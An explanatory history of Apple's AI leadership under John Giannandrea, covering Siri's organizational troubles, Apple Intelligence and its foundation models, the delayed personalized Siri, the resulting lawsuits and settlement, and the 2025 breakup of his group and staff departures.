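# Apple's AI leadership from John Giannandrea to the 2025 reorganization

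## Giannandrea's appointment and Apple's AI group, 2018 to 2023

John Giannandrea, a Scottish-born software engineer, led artificial intelligence (AI) at Apple from 2018 to 2025. Apple hired him from Google to improve its voice assistant, Siri, and to bring its scattered AI work into one organization, the AI/ML group (ML is machine learning, the training of software on data). The group lasted about seven years. After failing to ship a Siri upgrade it had promised in June 2024, Apple moved parts of the group to other executives during 2025 and announced Giannandrea's retirement that December. Apple's own account consists of a few press releases and short statements. Most of what is known about events inside the company comes from current and former employees who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg, The Information and The New York Times, and readers cannot check their motives.

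### Siri and Apple's structure before 2018

Siri, which Apple introduced on the iPhone in 2011, answers spoken questions and carries out spoken commands, such as setting a timer. Within a few years, Google, Amazon and others had assistants that felt far more advanced, while Siri still struggled with basic comprehension, according to *Why Apple hasn’t cracked AI* (Gurman and Bennett, 2025), a Bloomberg Businessweek article that draws on interviews with Apple insiders. Siri's best asset was its close integration with the iPhone. That mattered less by the spring of 2018 because the competition had moved to voice-controlled speakers, as Meyer (2018) pointed out in *Apple Just Poached Google’s AI Chief. Now Maybe Siri Will Get Smarter*.

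Apple divides its work by function, or type of expertise, while most companies of its size put one executive in charge of each product line. Stratechery's 2016 analysis *Apple's Organizational Crossroads* listed the groups: design, product marketing, operations, software engineering under Craig Federighi, hardware engineering, and hardware technologies. Eddy Cue ran services as a senior vice president. No executive at that level ran the iPhone or the Mac, and the company kept a single profit-and-loss account, so every product depended on cooperation among the groups.

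Stratechery argued that this arrangement suits devices and hurts online services. A company gets one chance to make a phone right, so Apple organized its schedules and checks to deliver a near-perfect product on a fixed date. An online service is never finished, and its makers do best to release an adequate version early and then change it several times a week. Apple tied its service releases to new hardware, and its secrecy led teams to rebuild components that colleagues already had. Stratechery cited Siri as one example. It proposed separating services from devices and making their managers responsible for financial results.

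AI posed a further difficulty because it belonged to no function. Several employees told Gurman and Bennett that top executives had long attributed Apple's trouble with AI partly to the work being spread across many product development teams. Responsibility for Siri had changed several times before it passed to Federighi.

### The hire and the remit

Giannandrea had been a senior engineer at General Magic, a startup founded by former members of Apple's Macintosh team, and chief technologist of Netscape's browser group. He then co-founded Tellme Networks, a speech recognition company, and in 2005 co-founded Metaweb with Danny Hillis. Google bought Metaweb in 2010 for its database of facts, Freebase, and used it to build the Knowledge Graph, the store of facts behind many answers in Google Search. The SETI Institute's short biography, *John Giannandrea*, credits him with founding the Knowledge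 Graph team and later overseeing Google's research in areas including computer perception, language understanding and quantum computing. Google eventually put him in charge of search as well and merged the two divisions. CMSWire considered the choice significant because Google would normally have promoted someone from the search team to run its core business.

In April 2018 Giannandrea left for Apple, where he became one of 16 executives who reported directly to Tim Cook, then the chief executive. Silicon Republic's *Apple hires former Google AI chief to lead machine-learning strategy* (2018) quoted an email to staff in which Cook stressed that Giannandrea "shares our commitment to privacy". Federighi, who was giving up Siri, was visibly excited when he told his senior staff about the hire, according to Gurman and Bennett. "This is exactly the kind of person we needed for AI," he said.

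The transfer became public in July. SiliconANGLE's *Apple combines its Siri and AI teams under former Googler John Giannandrea* (2018) relayed a TechCrunch report that Giannandrea would now oversee the Siri team and the team behind Core ML, the toolkit outside developers use to run machine learning models in their apps. Industry analyst Patrick Moorhead told SiliconANGLE that Apple needed consistency across all its AI, and another analyst, Holger Mueller, called the change overdue. Both teams kept their existing structures, so the unification was at first a change in reporting lines, and the Siri team kept whatever habits and feuds it had.

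On December 20, 2018, Apple promoted him to senior vice president of Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence Strategy. In its press release, Apple (2018) wrote that he oversaw "the strategy for AI and Machine Learning across all Apple products and services" and the development of Core ML and Siri. He set strategy for every product, but the release named only those two technologies as ones whose development he directed, and Federighi still ran the operating systems through which Siri reached customers. Apple had added another function to a functional company, contrary to Stratechery's advice, and the new function depended on the older ones to ship anything.

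How much authority Giannandrea had in practice is disputed. The technology commentator M.G. Siegler observed that outsiders often struggle in Apple's leadership, and that Giannandrea, a quiet and relaxed manager, lacked the standing of executives who had served under Steve Jobs. Siegler also pointed to Bloomberg's reporting that Federighi was slow to see the importance of AI, which seems inconsistent with Giannandrea's warm welcome in 2018. Both reports could be true if Federighi was glad to hand AI to someone else, though neither establishes that he was.

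### What the group ran and what it shipped

Giannandrea began with Siri and machine learning, then took on the development of Apple's self-driving car and later a robotics team formed after the car project, according to the Apple news site AppleInsider. Apple never announced that he had taken on the car or robotics. It cancelled the car in 2024 after spending a decade and billions of dollars on it. Gurman and Bennett reported that it did so partly because it had concluded that its AI could not deliver full autonomy. Giannandrea lost responsibility for both Siri and robotics in 2025. When it announced his retirement, Apple (2025) said his group covered the company's own AI models, search and knowledge, machine learning research, and AI infrastructure.

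The research arm was large and, by Apple's standards, open. AppleInsider tried to list the Apple employees named on the company's published research, but gave up after about 4 of 96 pages of papers, with nearly 200 names collected. Publishing those names was a change for a company that asks some employees to conceal which team they work on. AI researchers elsewhere expect to publish under their own names.

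Before generative AI (systems that write text or make images), Apple's AI work appeared in its products as many small features. 9to5Mac's *Apple using machine learning for almost everything, and privacy-first approach actually better* quoted examples Giannandrea gave Samuel Axon of Ars Technica in an August 2020 interview: language translation, on-device dictation, and health features that track sleep and hand washing. Another feature was handwriting with the Apple Pencil, the iPad's stylus. iMore's *Apple believes it is the leader in machine learning, even over Google* reported his recollection, from the same interview, that Apple had no machine learning team working on handwriting when he arrived. Apple later added Live Text, which lets users copy words out of a photograph, and Visual Look Up, which identifies objects in one. The Eclectic Light Company's *Live Text, Visual Look Up, Face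 Recognition, ML and Privacy* (2022) explained that both run on the Neural Engine, a part of Apple's own chips for machine learning, and that the user's data stays on the machine.

Apple shipped these features while Giannandrea set the strategy, but it is less clear which of them his own engineers built. An anonymous source quoted in AppleInsider said he never spent much time on features such as Siri and preferred to work on the underlying systems.

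### Models on the device

Giannandrea defended his approach most directly in the 2020 interview. Critics held that Apple would lose in AI because it refused to gather users' data on Google's scale. They argued that machine learning systems improve with more training data, which Google could get from search and Android phones, while Apple had promised its customers privacy. Meyer had raised the same worry the day after the hire became public.

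Giannandrea told Axon that he understood why people thought bigger models in data centers were more accurate, but that the idea was "actually technically wrong", according to AppleInsider's *Apple's John Giannandrea talks Apple Silicon, moving from Google to Apple*. He thought it better to "run the model close to the data" than to move the data around. A phone that recognizes handwriting or speech by itself doesn't need to send either to a server, so the engineering choice and the privacy promise supported each other. He said he had joined Apple because machine learning could affect more of people's lives there than at Google.

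Giannandrea was also somewhat unenthusiastic about AI as a subject in itself. Huddleston (2017), in *Google’s AI Chief Is ‘Definitely Not Worried About the AI Apocalypse’*, reported that he complained of a "huge amount of unwarranted hype around AI" while still at Google. Apple was similarly restrained in public. In September 2023, Selleck (2023), in *How Apple is already using machine learning and AI in iOS*, noted that the company still seldom used the term "artificial intelligence" and preferred "machine learning", which it applied to particular features.

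His argument was a good one for the tasks Apple was then working on, such as dictation and text recognition, which need models small enough to fit on a phone. It held up much less well for large language models, the neural networks behind ChatGPT, which learn to predict and produce language from very large amounts of text and which improved greatly as they were made larger. Apple partly conceded this when it later built servers to handle requests too large for the device. AppleInsider nonetheless credits him with the company's greatest strength in AI, a system that uses the device first and private servers second. His general approach outlasted him. AppleInsider's *Apple leadership may have differing views on AI strategy* (2026) described Apple in November 2026 as seemingly still on the course he had set.

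### The April 2023 account of the Siri team

In April 2023 Wayne Ma of The Information published a long report on Siri, based on interviews with more than three dozen former employees of Apple's AI and machine learning groups. They blamed "organizational dysfunction and a lack of ambition", as quoted by 9to5Mac. MacRumors' *Report Details Turmoil Behind Apple's AI Efforts* gave the fullest summary of their claims.

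By 2018, they said, the Siri team had "devolved into a mess, driven by petty turf battles between senior leaders". Its leaders did not want to pay for tools to analyze how people used the assistant, and engineers could not find out basic facts such as how many users it had. Giannandrea took over at about this time, so he inherited at least some of these problems. In 2019, during his tenure, engineers working on answers drawn from the web clashed with designers, who demanded near-perfect accuracy before release. The engineers spent months arguing that people did not need to verify every answer, a requirement that made it impossible to cover the range of questions users asked. The designers also repeatedly turned down a button for reporting bad answers, because they wanted Siri to appear "all-knowing". Without those reports, the machine learning engineers had little means of studying the assistant's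 mistakes.

Cook and other senior executives asked for changes to prevent embarrassing replies, and Apple preferred answers that a team of about 20 writers had prepared in advance. Executives dismissed proposals for longer back-and-forth conversation, the ability that made ChatGPT popular, as gimmicky and hard to control.

The best-documented quarrel was over two plans for Siri. Blackbird, which began in 2019, aimed to rewrite Siri from scratch as a lightweight assistant that would run on the iPhone and let app developers create many of its functions. Demonstrations impressed employees who saw them. Two senior leaders of the Siri team backed a rival plan, Siri X, which moved the existing assistant's processing onto the device without redesigning it. Siri X won, and Apple reassigned hundreds of Blackbird's staff to it, who had mostly finished the work by 2021. Former employees blamed the privacy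 policy for some of Siri's limits, but it cannot explain why Apple chose the less ambitious plan, since both would have run on the phone.

Ma's sources were all former employees, who are more likely than those who stayed to think a company badly run. But there were many of them, and their complaints are specific. The complaints also closely match Stratechery's diagnosis from seven years earlier that a team trying to improve a service by trial and error had to meet standards Apple had developed for finished devices.

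At least three engineers who worked on AI models, including Srinivasan Venkatachary, left Apple for Google after its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, personally recruited them. The Decoder's *Apple struggles with AI and Siri* reported that Tim Cook tried to persuade them to stay.

### ChatGPT and the chip budget

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the large technology companies rushed to buy graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run large language models. Apple's first known response was an argument about money, which Tripp Mickle of The New York Times reported in April 2025. According to heise online's *Apple's CFO allegedly blocked the procurement of GPUs*, Mickle cited five people familiar with the matter.

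In early 2023, by this account, Giannandrea asked Cook for more chips. Apple was then working with roughly 50,000 GPUs, already over five years old, while Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta were buying hundreds of thousands. Cook approved doubling the team's chip budget. Luca Maestri, the chief financial officer, then cut the increase to less than half of what Cook had approved and encouraged the team to make its existing chips more efficient. 9to5Mac's *Tim Cook approved big AI investment in 2023* quoted the passage, and MacRumors (2025) gave the same figures.

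Several retellings wrongly said that Maestri halved the budget. According to the Times's wording, the budget still rose. If it had been 100, Cook approved raising it to 200, and Maestri allowed a total of less than 150.

An Apple spokeswoman disputed the implication, telling the Times that the company had fulfilled Giannandrea's request over time, according to Laptop Mag's *Inside Apple’s AI struggles*. Her statement does not contradict the report, because Apple could have granted less than half of the request at first and the rest later. But the delay still hurt the team in 2023. Mickle's sources said the shortage forced it to negotiate with Google and Amazon for computing power, and that Apple did some of its AI development on Google's chips because Nvidia's were hard to get.

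Apple watchers differed over how much the episode explains. AppleInsider's *Apple hampered its Siri ambitions by penny-pinching* acknowledged that Maestri might have had unlucky timing or the engineers might have argued their case badly, and asked why Cook had not overruled him. 9to5Mac found it hard to believe that a company with Apple's cash had let a budget dispute hold it back, and doubted that one decision was entirely to blame. That doubt seems right. A chip shortage in 2023 could slow the training of Apple's language models, but Siri's designers and engineers had been at odds since at least 2019. Gurman and Bennett's sources also said that Apple had for years employed far fewer people in AI than its competitors and bought fewer GPUs.

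## Apple Intelligence and the Siri upgrade that did not ship, 2024 to early 2025

Apple responded publicly to ChatGPT on June 10, 2024, at its annual Worldwide Developers Conference (WWDC). It introduced Apple Intelligence, a set of generative AI features for the iPhone, iPad and Mac that would draw on "personal context", meaning the user's own messages, appointments and files (Apple, 2024). Most of the features were modest, and would rewrite text, summarize emails and notifications, or make pictures and custom emoji from a description. The ambitious one was personalized Siri, an upgrade that would search the user's data, read what was on the screen and act inside apps. Apple shipped the modest features over the next nine months but not personalized Siri, and Giannandrea lost control of the assistant as a result.

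### Two models and an outside chatbot

Apple built the features on its own language models, the Apple Foundation Models. The smaller one runs on the device. Apple usually rounds its size to 3 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, but the figures in the company's technical report, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2024), add up to 2.73 billion. Because models that small tend to be weak, Apple trained a model with 6.4 billion parameters, removed the less useful parts, and trained the remainder to imitate a larger model's predictions. The imitation raised its results by about 5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and by about 3% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

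The model also had to fit in a phone's memory. Apple (2024) reported compressing the parameters to an average of 3.7 bits each, so the model takes up about 1.3 gigabytes instead of the 5.5 or so it would take up at the usual 16 bits.

Apple then specialized the model with adapters, small sets of extra parameters each trained for one task, such as summarizing or proofreading. When a user asks for a summary, the phone loads the summarizing adapter on top of the shared model, then swaps in another when the task changes. An adapter typically takes up only tens of megabytes, so a phone can hold many.

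Requests too large for the device go to a bigger model on Private Cloud Compute, servers that run on Apple's own chips and are designed so that the company cannot read or keep the data. Apple did not disclose the server model's size, according to VentureBeat's *iOS gets an AI upgrade*. For some harder questions, Siri could ask the user's permission to pass the request to ChatGPT. According to Gurman and Bennett's reporting, which the blogger Tsai (2025) summarized in *Why Apple Still Hasn’t Cracked AI*, Giannandrea had wanted Google's chatbot, Gemini, instead because he had privacy concerns about OpenAI, but he lost the argument to Apple's corporate development team.

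Apple's human graders preferred the device model's answers to those of several larger open models, including Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. The server model compared favorably with GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. Apple also compared it with OpenAI's stronger GPT-4, but did not name GPT-4 among the models that its own had beaten.

The 2025 edition of *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* describes replacement models that could interpret images, call software tools and work in 16 languages. It also describes a redesigned server model and access to the on-device model for outside developers. Independent researchers later tested the server model for *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026). They measured noticeably lower scores than Apple had reported when they put five worked examples in the prompt, and scores close to Apple's when they asked the model to reason step by step.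 With both methods, the model scored well below the leading models.

### The mother's flight

In the best-known demonstration at WWDC, one of Giannandrea's deputies asked Siri when her mother's flight would land, what their lunch plans were, and how to get there. She did not say which flight she meant or where she had stored the details.

To answer the question about the flight, Siri first had to find the right email. Apple planned to do this with a semantic index, a store on the device that lets software search messages and files by meaning instead of exact wording. Siri then had to extract the flight's details and, because the email would contain only the scheduled time, check live flight data. To find the lunch plans, it had to search the user's text messages in the same way and work out which conversation was about that day, then pass the location to Maps and request a route. Siri would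 control apps through app intents, a format developers use to describe the actions in their apps that Siri can trigger.

Each step uses the result of the one before, so if Siri picks last year's email, it will look up the wrong flight. Suppose, for illustration, that the flight question takes three steps, and each succeeds or fails independently. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, Siri is right only about 73% of the time. For Siri to be right 95% of the time, each step must succeed about 98.3% of the time (0.983 × 0.983 × 0.983 ≈ 0.95).

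Apple's internal results were close to that second case. In March 2025 Robby Walker, who managed Siri under Giannandrea, told his staff that the new features worked properly only two-thirds to 80% of the time, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in *Siri's Growing Pains*, from the Wisconsin School of Business. Under the same three-step assumption, each step would have succeeded 87% to 93% of the time. Each part could therefore have looked good by itself while Siri still failed on one-fifth to one-third of requests.

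### What Apple released and what it delayed

Apple had advertised the iPhone 16 as "built from the ground up" for Apple Intelligence, but the phone went on sale in September 2024 without any of the features. Apple released the first of them, including the writing tools and summaries, on October 28. Genmoji, the custom emoji, followed on December 11, according to Apple, and notifications ranked by urgency came in March 2025. Siri got a new look and let users type their requests, but it still lacked the abilities Apple had demonstrated. Tsai thought that putting the new design on the old assistant confused people and wasted the chance to get them to try the better version later.

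Users found that Apple Intelligence summaries had turned headlines from the BBC, The New York Times and others into false statements, and in January 2025 Apple suspended summaries for news apps. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, understood that the small model on the phone produced the summaries, and he argued that no one should publish machine-made headlines without human review. Apple's technical overview had already acknowledged that summaries sometimes dropped important details. Summarizing a headline is much simpler than handling the flight request, because the phone already has the text it needs.

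Apple aimed to release personalized Siri in April 2025, according to Gurman and Bennett. Weeks before the planned release of iOS 18.4, Federighi began running a test version on his own phone. He was shocked to find that many of the advertised features did not work, including looking up a driver's license number by voice. Apple moved the release to May and then postponed it indefinitely. In early March it told the public that the features would arrive "in the coming year", and it took down a video advertisement for them, as Axios reported in *Delays cast a cloud over Apple Intelligence* (2025). Later that month Apple put Mike Rockwell, who had led work on its Vision Pro headset, in charge of Siri.

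On an earnings call in May, Cook blamed the delay almost entirely on quality and said the work was "taking a bit longer than we thought", as Gurman and Bennett reported. Users got the features in 2026 as part of a rebuilt assistant, Siri AI.

### Explanations from inside the company

Cook did not explain why the quality was poor. Current and former employees gave several reasons, mainly to Wayne Ma of The Information in April 2025 and to Gurman and Bennett in May.

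One explanation for the delay is indecision. The Information reported that the Siri team considered building a small model for the phone, Mini Mouse, to handle simple tasks such as setting an alarm, and a large one in the cloud, Mighty Mouse, for harder jobs such as booking a ride to the user's next meeting. Siri's leaders then decided on a single large model to handle everything in the cloud, which would have undone much of Siri X, the earlier project that moved Siri's processing onto the device. More changes of direction followed, and some frustrated engineers left. The code names come from one former employee, but Apple later said that it had replaced one design with another. These changes could easily have delayed the team by months, but they do not explain why Apple announced the features before it had settled on a plan.

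More than half a dozen former members of the AI/ML group blamed its leaders and said Walker lacked ambition and avoided risk, according to 9to5Mac's *This is how Apple’s big Siri shake-up happened, per report*, which quotes Ma's article. Apple engineers nicknamed the group "AIMLess", and employees described Siri as a "hot potato" that teams kept passing on without improving. Giannandrea reportedly believed he could fix Siri with the right training data and better collection of answers from the web. He also told employees that chatbots like ChatGPT added little value for users, as Tsai (2025) noted in *How Apple Fumbled Siri’s AI Makeover*.

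Giannandrea was not alone in doubting chatbots. Federighi said in June 2025 that a chatbot had never been Apple's goal, so such doubts cannot explain why Giannandrea lost Siri and Federighi gained it. The complaints about Walker are more specific, but they come from people who had left. Apple's decision to move Siri shows that Cook had lost patience with Siri's management, but it does not show that management was the main reason the upgrade did not ship.

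Friction between Giannandrea's group and Federighi's software group is easier to document. The software group had built its own AI team, Intelligent Systems, with hundreds of engineers, and people at Apple credited it with many of the Apple Intelligence features that shipped. Staff also quarreled over the AI/ML group's higher pay, faster promotions, longer vacations and shorter days. Federighi's people had easier tasks, so their record of shipping features does not prove they were better at finishing things. A writing tool works on text the user has already selected, while personalized Siri had to find its material first. Federighi's surprise at the test version is stronger evidence of a problem between the groups, because he ran the operating system that was supposed to contain the new Siri and apparently did not know how badly it worked until shortly before release.

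Ma also attributed part of the trouble to Apple's strict position on privacy. Apple does not train its foundation models on users' private data or interactions, a restriction that had worried critics since 2018. It also told its engineers to build features only with Apple's own models, until Federighi allowed them to use open-source models from other companies. Both restrictions probably made Siri worse. But the emails and messages Siri needed were already on the phone, and Apple had built Private Cloud Compute to run larger models while keeping its privacy promise.

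The chip shortage that followed the 2023 budget dispute is a similarly limited explanation. It may well have delayed Apple's models or kept them small. But Apple trained its 2024 server model on 8,192 of Google's AI chips, according to its technical report, so by then it could get large-scale computing power from outside.

### Two architectures

Gurman and Bennett's sources also described a technical problem with how Apple had split Siri's software to get the new features out quickly. Old code handled familiar tasks such as alarms, while new code handled requests that drew on personal data. Employees said individual features looked good, but the system broke down when engineers merged the code and tested everything together. Some called the work "whack-a-mole" because fixing one bug produced several more, according to *Apple's AI rollout has not gone very smoothly* in Tom's Guide.

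Federighi gave Apple's version in June 2025, in a joint interview with Greg Joswiak, the company's marketing chief. *This is what really happened with Siri and Apple Intelligence* (Ulanoff, 2025) is the fullest published account. Federighi said Apple had worked on two architectures, V1 and V2. As WWDC 2024 approached, V1 was running inside the company, and Apple was highly confident of releasing it by December, or by spring at the latest. He said Apple announced the features because people wanted a complete picture of its AI plans. Engineers then spent months making V1 work with more app intents and search more accurately, but it never became reliable enough. In spring 2025 Apple abandoned V1 for V2, the more thorough design it had wanted in the long run.

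Federighi denied that this meant starting over. He said V1 was "sort of half of the V2 architecture", and Apple was now extending it across all of Siri. If V1 covered only half of the design, the rest of Siri presumably still ran on older code, as Bloomberg's sources had described a month earlier. Divided software is therefore the best-supported explanation for the delay, since Apple and its anonymous critics agree on the main points. It also fits Walker's figures, because a multistep task can fail at more points in a system built from two halves.

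Apple chose to advertise V1 when it already had a replacement in mind, although Federighi presented the problem as purely technical. According to Ulanoff, Apple now refuses to give a release date until V2 works well enough for customers to try.

### Whether the demonstration was real

Ma reported that the WWDC demonstration surprised members of the Siri team, who had never seen working versions of the features. According to one former employee, the only new feature active on test devices at the time was the colorful ribbon that pulses around the edge of the screen. Apple had previously shown only features that already ran on test devices, after its marketing team checked that they could be released on time. Some retellings went further, and one that Tsai quoted called the demonstration "effectively fictitious".

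Apple's executives denied that the personalized Siri features shown at WWDC 2024 were fake. MacRumors' *Apple Says Personalized Siri Features Shown at WWDC Last Year Were Real* (2025) quoted Federighi telling The Wall Street Journal, "We were filming real working software". Pixel Envy's *Apple Insists It Had a Working Version of Personalized Siri Features* reported that Joswiak denied the demonstration was "demoware", a mock-up made only for show. Spoonauer (2025), in *Apple WWDC Interview*, reported that Apple had built the demonstrations with V1.

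Gurman and Bennett's description falls between these accounts. They reported that Apple's videos showed an early prototype doing what the company thought the finished system would do consistently. If so, Federighi could be telling the truth about the filming and Ma's source about the test devices, since Apple could have filmed an unreliable prototype until it worked. The accounts still conflict, because it is odd that people on the Siri team had not seen V1 if it worked well enough to justify high confidence. Apple could settle the matter by showing V1 to outsiders, but Federighi did not offer to demonstrate either version.

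Software probably did produce what viewers saw in the demonstration, but the demonstration was misleading about how close that software was to being a product.

### The lawsuits

Customers began suing within two weeks of the announced delay. The first case, filed in federal court in San Jose on March 19, 2025, accused Apple of false advertising and unfair competition (Axios, *Apple sued for false advertising over Apple Intelligence*, 2025). The plaintiffs argued that Apple had sold phones by promoting features that "will not exist for two or more years". Apple had marketed the features worldwide in iPhone 16 advertisements with the actor Bella Ramsey (Information Age, *Apple to pay iPhone users over delayed Siri AI*). The National Advertising Division, a US advertising industry watchdog, concluded that Apple had falsely suggested the new Siri was "available now" (CTV News, *Apple agrees to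 US$250M settlement over AI Siri claims*).

Apple and the plaintiffs reached an initial agreement in December 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *Apple settles Siri AI lawsuit*, and filed the terms in May 2026. Apple agreed to pay $250 million and admitted no wrongdoing. The settlement covers people who bought an iPhone 16 or iPhone 15 Pro in the United States between June 10, 2024 and March 29, 2025. The Next Web's *Apple settles the consumer Siri lawsuit for $250m* puts their number at about 36 million. They can receive $25 to $95 per device, but even before legal fees, the fund could pay $25 on only 10 million devices, so payments can stay in that range only if most owners don't file a claim.

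In July 2026, a judge approved Apple's $250 million settlement over delayed Siri features (Miller, *Apple Siri settlement*, 2026). iPhone owners could file claims from September 21 (Viviani, *iPhone owners included in Apple’s $250 million settlement can begin filing claims*, 2026) and have until December 21 (AppleInsider, *Claim your $25 in Apple's $250 million settlement over delayed Siri features*, 2026).

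Apple also faces a suit from shareholders, led by South Korea's National Pension Service, who say the delays cost them billions in stock losses. In February 2026 Apple asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that the plaintiffs had made an "unsupported leap" in blaming fraud for temporary falls in its share price (AppleInsider, *Lawsuit over delayed Siri features reaches massive $250M settlement*, 2026). The judge had not ruled when the consumer settlement became public in May. If the shareholders' case goes ahead, Apple may have to hand over internal messages about what its executives knew of Siri's condition when they advertised it. By settling with its customers, Apple avoided a trial that could have exposed the same messages.

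## How Apple divided Giannandrea's organization in 2025

Apple broke up the AI/ML group in stages and issued a press release only for the last. It moved Siri out of the group in March 2025 and robotics in April. In December it distributed the remaining teams, announced Giannandrea's retirement and hired Amar Subramanya from Microsoft to run some of them.

### Siri goes to Mike Rockwell

On Thursday, March 20, Bloomberg reported that Tim Cook had lost confidence in Giannandrea's ability to "execute on product development" and was giving Siri to Mike Rockwell. Apple told its staff the same day (Nusca, 2025, *Why Apple made changes to Siri leadership*). Deccan Chronicle ran the full Bloomberg text under the title *Apple Shuffles AI Executive Ranks in Bid to Turn Around Siri*.

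With Rockwell, Apple chose someone who had finished a difficult product over someone who knew the underlying science. He had joined Apple's hardware engineering group in 2015 and led the Vision Pro headset from idea to release in February 2024. The headset sold poorly, but getting it to market took several technical breakthroughs and an organization of thousands. Rockwell had never led an AI group and had no standing among machine learning researchers, but he had criticized Siri inside the company and spent years proposing to senior executives that Apple make it more personal.

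Rockwell now reported to Craig Federighi, so Siri returned to the software group that had run it until 2018. This was the fourth time Siri had moved to a new senior executive. Scott Forstall, then head of iPhone software, oversaw Siri at its launch in 2011. Eddy Cue took over in 2012, Federighi in 2017 and Giannandrea in 2018. Rockwell brought the Vision Pro's software teams with him. The headset's hardware team stayed under John Ternus, the head of hardware engineering, whom Apple named as its next chief executive in April 2026.

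Bloomberg also reported that the change had been "months in the making" and predated the announcement of the Siri delay. In 2024 Apple had asked Kim Vorrath, a deputy of Rockwell's known for rescuing troubled projects, to advise the Siri team. In January 2025 she joined the AI/ML group to oversee its schedules and programs. Aimee Nugent, another of his managers with a similar reputation, began moving to Siri a few days before Rockwell did.

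These dates suggest that Apple knew Siri was in trouble well before it told customers. They are weaker evidence that Cook had already decided to take Siri away from Giannandrea, because Vorrath's January job made her one of Giannandrea's deputies, and Apple might have sent her to help him succeed.

Giannandrea kept research, testing, AI technologies and, for the moment, robotics. According to the Deccan Chronicle, Apple did not want him to leave abruptly because that would have drawn attention to its problems with AI. Bloomberg's sources had mixed views of him but credited him with attracting leading researchers to a company that had few.

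### New Siri managers and the robotics transfer

A month later Rockwell replaced or demoted many of the managers he had inherited. MacRumors' *Siri Management Team Gets Overhaul After Apple Intelligence Failure* (2025), which summarized another Bloomberg report, named the new managers. Ranjit Desai, who had long led Vision Pro engineering, took charge of Siri's engineering, and Olivier Gutknecht, who also came from the Vision Pro team, took charge of its user experience. Nate Begeman, a Vision Pro engineering director, and Tom Duffy, who worked on the core of Apple's operating systems, moved to work on Siri's underlying architecture. Rockwell also reorganized the teams for speech, language understanding and performance.

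Most of these people had built an operating system. That experience suited the immediate problem, since engineers had said that Siri's old and new code broke when they combined it. Rockwell also remained responsible for the headset's software, so he was not working on Siri full time.

Robotics was the next unit to leave Giannandrea's organization. Gurman (2025), in *Apple to strip secret robotics unit from AI chief*, reported on April 24 that Apple would move the unit to Ternus by the end of the month. Kevin Lynch, who had earlier managed Apple Watch software and the cancelled car, ran the unit. His team was developing a tabletop robot with an artificial limb that would move an iPad-like screen, and had discussed a robot that could move around a house. Ternus already had a separate team working on robotics hardware, so the transfer put both parts of the project under him. It also gave the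 hardware division software and algorithm teams, which it did not usually manage.

Gurman's sources said Giannandrea had by then lost hundreds of engineers in one year. They described the loss of robotics both as a further demotion and as a way for his group to focus on AI models. He later lost Core ML and other teams close to consumer products.

### Federighi's AI team and the rule on outside models

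Federighi's software group already had an AI team, Intelligent Systems, which was behind many of the Apple Intelligence features that shipped. Former employees told Wayne Ma of The Information that the team had reacted to ChatGPT much faster than Giannandrea's group. In the passage quoted in MacStories' *How Could Apple Use Open-Source AI Models?*, they said senior leaders under Giannandrea showed no sense of urgency, while those at Intelligent Systems immediately began sharing research papers and discussing uses for the iPhone. The team then showed Federighi demonstrations in which AI understood what was on a phone's screen and let people move through apps by talking naturally. Apple promised much the same abilities for Siri in June 2024.

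The demonstrations ran on OpenAI's models. 9to5Mac's *Craig Federighi’s leadership has already resulted in this major Siri pivot* reported, citing the same article, that Apple's managers had barred engineers in 2023 from using outside models except as a benchmark for Apple's own. Giannandrea's group was mainly responsible for building Apple's models, which software engineers found much worse than OpenAI's. One executive therefore had promising features but depended on another for models good enough to run them.

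After Federighi took over Siri, he told its machine learning engineers to do whatever produced the best features, even if that meant using open-source models, according to one unnamed person. MacStories cautioned that this did not necessarily mean shipping such a model, since Apple could use a stronger outside model to train its own small one.

By the middle of 2025, Apple was considering running Siri on models from Anthropic or OpenAI, according to the Bloomberg report summarized in Engadget's *Apple may power Siri with Anthropic or OpenAI models amid AI struggles*. It was also still developing a version based on its own models. Giannandrea still managed the team that made those models, but Federighi and Rockwell were deciding whether Siri would use them.

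### The departures

Ruoming Pang, who ran that team of about 100 people, left for Meta in July. Gurman (2025), in *Apple loses its top AI models executive to Meta’s hiring spree*, called it the most significant departure from Apple's AI ranks since work on Apple Intelligence began. Pang had joined Apple from Alphabet in 2021. Tom Gunter, a senior deputy, had left in June and also ended up at Meta.

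Zhifeng Chen succeeded Pang. Most of the engineers had reported directly to Pang, but under Chen they were to report to managers, who would report to him.

Meta offered Pang tens of millions of dollars a year, according to Gurman's sources. MacRumors' *Apple Loses Robotics AI Researcher to Meta* (2025) put the package at $200 million. The two figures are consistent if the package covered several years.

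The search team lost its leaders even faster. Robby Walker, who had managed Siri until the spring, then led a group called Answers, Information and Knowledge, which was building an AI web search system to compete with ChatGPT. According to Reuters, he joined Apple in 2013 and took the new post in April 2025. In September, Bloomberg's *Apple AI and Search Executive Robby Walker to Leave Company* (2025) reported that he would leave in October, after Apple had sharply reduced his duties and staff. It also quoted his defense of the Siri team at a March meeting, where he said the team had swum hundreds of miles, "but we still didn't swim to Hawaii". Apple World Today's *Apple AI exec who previously oversaw Siri is departing in October* had no word on his next employer.

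Frank Chu, another senior search executive, had gone to Meta in August. Ke Yang replaced Walker, but Bloomberg's *Apple’s Head of ChatGPT-Like AI Search Effort to Leave for Meta* (2025) reported on October 15 that Yang was leaving for Meta too, within weeks of taking over. The group then passed to Benoit Dupin, who already managed other machine learning work at Apple, according to PYMNTS's *Apple AI Crises Deepen as Search Exec Ke Yang Moves to Meta*. It had three heads in about a month while preparing a central part of the Siri release planned for the following March.

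Jian Zhang, Apple's lead AI researcher for robotics, joined Meta's robotics studio on September 2. Three more people from the foundation models team left for OpenAI and Anthropic around the same time.

AppleInsider argued that the press made too much of the departures, because Apple's AI staff was large, reports seldom explained why people had left, and many of the senior people who left had been there for six years or more, a normal time to move on. That criticism is fair for the AI staff as a whole, but the losses were concentrated in the models team. About a dozen people left that team, according to the Bloomberg text in Deccan Chronicle's *Apple AI Head John Giannandrea to Leave After Chaotic Stint*. If the team had about 100 members, that is roughly one in eight. They included the team's founder, Pang, who had been at Apple for only about four years.

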